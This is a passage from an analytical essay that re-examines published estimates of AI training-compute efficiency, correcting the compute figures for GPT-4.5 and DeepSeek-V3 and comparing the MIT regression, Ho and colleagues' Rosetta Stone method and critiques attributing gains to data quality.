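Epoch AI has published two sets of numbers for GPT-4.5. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 6.4 × 10^25, a low-precision figure that Epoch AI appears to have imputed from benchmark scores, so using it here would be circular. Its analysis of OpenAI's spending is more useful because it starts from hardware. It gives a range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 processors running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 165 days would have taken about 700,000 H100s.

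The next table shows the share of the gain since Llama 2 70B that compute explains, recalculated separately with the study's main slope, its slope for major developers' larger models, and the slope corrected for attenuation.

| GPT-4.5 compute (FLOP) | Basis | β = 0.47 | β = 0.79 | β = 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10^27 | Recorded in the study | 68% | 114% | 161% |
| 5.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, high | 52% | 88% | 123% |
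| 1.2 × 10^26 | Hardware, low | 40% | 67% | 94% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | 35% | 58% | 82% |

With the study's own slope and the hardware estimates, compute explains 67% to 88% of the gain. It is still the largest single factor, but no longer accounts for everything. The odd inefficiency of GPT-4.5 also shrinks, from 1.3 logits to between 0.1 and 0.7, so most of it was probably an error in the compute record. (Correcting the record in the regression would change the slope as well, which this calculation ignores.)

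Mertens and colleagues knew that the LifeArchitect.AI figures were uncertain and reran the analysis on the other 793 models. The best model is then DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2%, and they again conclude that compute was the main source of the frontier gain, contributing 1.5 logits. The total gain from 30.2% to 73.2% is 1.84 logits. (Their table lists 2.5, apparently carried over from the GPT-4.5 comparison, and its four parts add up to 1.2.)

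The rerun has a problem of its own. It records DeepSeek-V3's compute as 10^25.8 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The recorded value matches the calculation with total parameters:

6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 6.0 × 10^25

With only active parameters counted, DeepSeek-V3's training compute is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 18 times lower than with total parameters. That is only four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At the study's slope of 0.79, the increase in compute explains 0.47 logits, or a quarter of the gain, and the rest would be equivalent to an efficiency multiplier of 55. Even at a slope of 1.11, compute explains about a third. Mistakenly counting total parameters would also help to explain why DeepSeek looks so much less efficient than other major developers. The rerun removes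 the guessed values but doesn't support the claim that compute dominates at the frontier.

The study finds that efficiency mattered more below the frontier. The least compute that any major developer used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for NVIDIA's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. Mertens and colleagues attribute the 50-fold fall about equally to shared progress and to developers' own techniques.

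Minitron is a doubtful example of using less compute, however. NVIDIA made it by pruning a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the result with distillation on 94 billion tokens. The figure of 10^21.4 FLOP counts only those tokens. Training the parent model on 8 trillion tokens had already taken about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, several times more than Flan-UL2. The study's definition of secret sauce includes teacher models, so the label is fair. But a developer without a parent model could not have used the same method to reach 15% with 10^21.4 FLOP.

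### The Rosetta Stone estimate

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason. They also dealt with the slope differently. Instead of estimating it from all models at once, they took it from families whose members share a recipe, so that better recipes can't pass for an effect of compute. Their method has three steps, starting from capabilities on the scale that links many benchmarks:

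1. Average k, the gain in capability for each unit of ln(compute), over the three Llama families, which gives 0.168.
2. Subtract k × ln(compute) from the capability of every model with known compute. What remains, b, measures the quality of the recipe.
3. Find how fast b rises among the models that were the most capable when released. The answer is 0.297 units a year.

The compute needed for a given capability then falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for this factor.

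Most of the range comes from k. If capability at the frontier rises by g a year and compute grows by a factor of R, the annual efficiency gain is:

e^(g/k) / R

This is the formula from the start of the section with natural logarithms. Setting g to 0.6 and R to 6 roughly reproduces the team's results. The efficiency gain is 3.3× a year with Llama 2's k of 0.20 and 25× a year with Llama 3.1's k of 0.12. A low k inflates the estimate both by attributing more of the capability gain to efficiency and by making each unit of that gain equivalent to more compute.

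The team couldn't explain why k is so low for Llama 3.1 and trusts that family's result less, but had no strong reason to drop it. Other choices moved the estimate too:

| Method | k | Annual gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama only | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 2 only | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 only | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) |
| Distilled models included, with Qwen 2.5 as a fourth family | 0.16 | 5× |
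| k from all models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1–6.5) |
| One regression on compute and release date | Not listed | 20× (7–40) |

The fifth row is probably too low. Newer models had both more compute and better recipes, so fitting one line through all of them attributes some of the recipes' benefit to compute. The last row has the opposite bias, because random errors in recorded compute lower the slope, which attributes more of the improvement to release date. The central estimate was 9× a year among the most efficient models of each date, rather than the most capable.

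Ho and colleagues also tried to avoid using k by looking for later models that reached the same capability with less compute. The reductions ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. These estimates can be badly wrong when the models were released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute, which would naively imply a gain of 5^12 a year.

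Missing token counts affect this method less than they affect the MIT regression. If a whole family shares the same wrong count, k is unchanged, but it then reflects only extra parameters, while much of the growth in frontier compute came from extra tokens. Errors in the frontier models' counts directly affect the efficiency estimate through R. Overstating annual compute growth by a factor of two halves the estimate.

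On the Rosetta Stone scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and efficiency alone would have contributed about 0.3 units of that (range 0.1 to 0.5). This is a roughly even split between compute and efficiency, whereas the MIT team attributes all frontier progress to compute. The GPT-4.5 correction removes some of the disagreement. Some also comes from reasoning models, which the Rosetta Stone data include and the main MIT fit excludes. When the MIT team added ten reasoning models, compute explained less of the frontier progress, though still the largest share.

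### What the efficiency gains consist of

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay revised in February 2026, lists three popular estimates that look consistent. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a 2.8× reduction per year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3×.

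The three numbers measure different things, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The first comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 older language models. *The Price of Progress* takes the fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score with open-weight models, where competition between hosts should keep prices close to costs, and divides it by the fall in hardware prices. This method has the advantage of needing no token counts, but it measures the cost of running models, not of training them. A developer that trains a smaller model on more text can lower the running cost without saving any training compute.

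There is a separate dispute over what counts as "algorithmic" progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of the efficiency gains in recent years came from better data, and that analyses based on FLOP miss this. By this account, few truly algorithmic improvements have had a large effect. The main one is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which itself depends on good datasets, while changes such as new optimisers matter far less. The argument is plausible, since the Apple team's controlled experiments found a multiplier of 4.7 from web text selection alone.

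Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that most of the efficiency gain may come from data quality, and that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. It still finds that nearly all the evidence points to fast gains of several times a year, possibly ten times or more. It also warns that existing estimates rest on "dubious statistical assumptions", and that relaxing some of them could change the results nearly tenfold. Epoch AI now prefers the term "software progress", which *AI software progress* defines to include algorithms, data quality and training techniques.

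Under that definition, counting gains from better data as efficiency gains is not a misattribution, because the regressions only separate compute from everything else. The objection still applies to synthetic data and distillation, where producing the better data took compute that is recorded under another model, and to data that resembles the benchmark. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all their models the same task training, the lead of newer models on MMLU-Pro shrank by a third, so part of the MIT study's period effect may come from practice with the test format.

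Ho and colleagues looked for such targeting on their own scale. They estimated models' capabilities separately from nine benchmarks that leading developers report and ten that those developers don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, though the test doesn't rule out a modest effect.

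A third criticism is that the size of efficiency gains may depend on the scale of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained models with and without certain innovations and compared how different architectures scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by the same team, reports that most of the innovations tested gave small gains that were the same at every scale, together less than 10×. Most of the historical gain came from innovations that help more as compute grows, above all the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

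For example, suppose an old design gains 0.6 logits per tenfold increase in compute, a new one gains 0.8, and the two tie at 10^20 FLOP. The old design needs 4.6 times as much compute to match the new one's score at 10^22 FLOP, and 22 times as much at 10^24. A forecaster tracking frontier models as they grew from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP would record a large efficiency gain, even though nobody had invented anything new. If compute stopped growing, much of the efficiency gain would stop too.

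Critics have objected that the experiments covered only six innovations and left out many techniques used in models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The team answers that it set out to explain the gains from 2012 to 2023, and that it considers several of the later techniques important.

Mertens and colleagues tested whether the efficiency gain depends on scale by fitting a separate slope for each period. The slopes were 0.64, 0.77 and 0.80, and the increases weren't statistically significant. The team sees no evidence of a change, but the test is weak because the standard errors are larger than the increases. If the point estimates were right, the ratio of the compute an early model needs to the compute of the late model it matches would grow about threefold for every hundredfold increase in scale, and no single multiplier would describe the gain. Ho and colleagues also assume that the gain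 doesn't depend on scale, and say they lack the data to test this.

Reasoning models have since weakened the link between compute and efficiency that made their effects so hard to separate. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the figure varies by benchmark. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute, so compute cannot explain the improvement if the slope of capability against compute is positive. The size of the efficiency gain still depends on that slope, and on whether a model's compute includes the compute of any larger model that generated training data for it.
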